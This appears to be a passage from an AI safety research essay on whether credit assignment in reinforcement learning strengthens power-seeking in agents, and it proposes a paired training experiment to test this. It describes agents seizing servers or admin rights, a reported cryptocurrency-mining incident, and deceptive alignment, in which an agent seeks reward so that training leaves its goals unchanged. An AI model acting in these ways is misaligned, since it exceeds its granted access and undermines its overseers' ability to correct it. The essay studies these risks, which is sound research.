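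One could argue instead that incidental habits matter more in practice, because usefulness doesn't limit them and nobody can predict them. Nobody seems to have defended this view in print, but some evidence supports it. An agent with accurate credit should stop renting servers when the next one costs more than it returns, but a habit that carries no penalty has no such limit. Developers can guess that an agent will seek more computing power, but few would have guessed that an instruction about answer tags could trigger needless web searches. And if an agent requests administrator rights in every task, an intruder who hijacks it can do more damage, however the habit arose.

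Those are good reasons for a security team to care about incidental habits, but poor reasons to expect power-seeking. A small penalty can remove a useless habit. A habit is also unlikely to adapt when blocked. If an operator refuses administrator rights to an agent that asks for them only out of habit, the agent has no reason to try another way of getting them. Redwood Research suspects that rote behaviour, such as writing fixed answers to faulty tests, is less dangerous than a motivation to earn reward, because it involves less ambition and depends more on familiar circumstances. That behaviour does earn reward, but the reasoning should apply at least as well to habits that earn nothing.

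A third possibility is that neither effect matters much, because a capable agent works out what to acquire in each new situation. Bostrom's argument fits this view, and the agent in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* chooses its strategy without any training. Ngo and colleagues describe a version called deceptive alignment, in which an agent seeks high reward partly so that training won't change its long-term goals. Each success would then reinforce those goals, even on tasks where there was nothing to acquire. More accurate credit for renting a server would hardly affect that reinforcement.

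Even if an agent plans, training still shapes its goals and influences which options it considers. A programming agent might understand an argument that seizing more machines would improve its chances of success and still keep writing code. Training may have taught it to write code without giving it the wider aim of getting the code written by any available means.

The importance of credit for useful acquisition therefore depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent relies mainly on learned behaviour, useful acquisition matters much more than incidental habits, because training consistently reinforces it across many tasks. If the agent relies mainly on planning, the goals it has learned matter more than how accurately training credited past acquisitions. Incidental habits are not central to the argument in either case.

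### What an acquisitive act is evidence for

An incident in which an agent takes something for no benefit provides little support for the argument, however alarming it is. Suppose accidents of training lead agents to take useless servers in 4% of tests, whether or not the four premises are true. Seeing an agent do so then shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the premises. Suppose also that agents would take useful servers in 12% of tests if the premises were true and in 4% if they were false. Seeing an agent take a useful server would then triple the odds in favour of the premises.

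An act that is useless now may have been useful in training, and it is more informative if it was. The agent that collected surplus keys learned to do so in training, where keys opened chests, so its behaviour supports the premise about generalisation. To judge an acquisition, we need to know whether it raised success in training, whether training made it more common, and whether the agent then did the same in new situations.

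The published account of ROME's cryptocurrency mining doesn't answer any of these questions. OpenAI's report on o1 is better evidence that access can help with a task, but one episode can't show that training made such behaviour more common.

### A paired training test

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training matched agents, some with crude credit assignment and others with accurate credit assignment. Nobody seems to have done this. Comparisons of credit methods usually measure success on benchmarks, while *Instrumental Choices* and *SysAdmin* tested finished models with different training histories.

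All agents would start from the same checkpoint and attempt the same kinds of task. Half would receive trajectory-level credit, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The rest would receive credit from replays with shared luck. This replay credit should replace the trajectory-level score. TWICE adds the two, but doing that here would make the reinforcement stronger as well as more accurate.

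Within each half, the researchers would vary whether the resource helps. Extra computing power would raise the success rate from 50% to 70% for some agents, while the others would succeed 60% of the time with or without it. If the agents initially took the computing power half the time, both versions would begin with the same average reward. The researchers would also test the starting checkpoint to see what the model did before reinforcement learning.

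Agents trained with accurate credit assignment should learn faster, so they might acquire more resources simply because they have learned more. The researchers should therefore compare agents twice, once after equal numbers of training episodes and once at equal success rates in training.

After training, every agent would attempt new kinds of task without further updates. The tasks would differ in whether the resource was familiar, useful, or permitted. In some, the agent would be told in the instructions that the resource couldn't help. An agent that planned well should then leave it alone, while one that acted from habit might take it anyway.

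Telling an acquisition rate of 12% from one of 8% takes about 450 attempts in each group by the two-standard-error criterion. The researchers would also need several training runs, since chance early in training can make otherwise identical agents behave differently. If the rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each group would need at least 13 runs, however many times the researchers tested each agent.

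The table gives the main possible results. Several of them could occur together.

| Result in new tasks | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agents acquire more if the resource helped in training, with either type of credit | Useful acquisition generalises even with crude credit |
| Accurate credit increases acquisition after equal training, but not at equal success rates | Accurate credit speeds up learning without making the tendency more general |
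| Accurate credit increases acquisition even at equal success rates | Accurate credit makes the tendency more general, which strengthens the argument |
| Accurate credit reduces only useless acquisition | Accurate credit removes incidental habits and leaves the argument intact |
| Accurate credit reduces useful acquisition as well | Accidental reinforcement may have contributed to the general tendency, so accurate credit might improve safety |
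| All agents acquire about as much as the starting checkpoint | Outcome-based training added little, and pretraining or fresh planning explains the behaviour |

The calculations for the running example suggest that accurate credit would mainly speed up learning. A fall in useful acquisition would be the most surprising result and the hardest to interpret. It could mean that accidental reinforcement had contributed to useful acquisition, or that accurate credit had taught the agents a narrower routine, tied to the exact situations in which the resource had helped. The researchers could test the second explanation by making the new tasks gradually less like the training tasks. If it is right, agents trained with accurate credit should acquire useful resources as often as the others in the most familiar tasks, but less often than the others as the tasks become less familiar.
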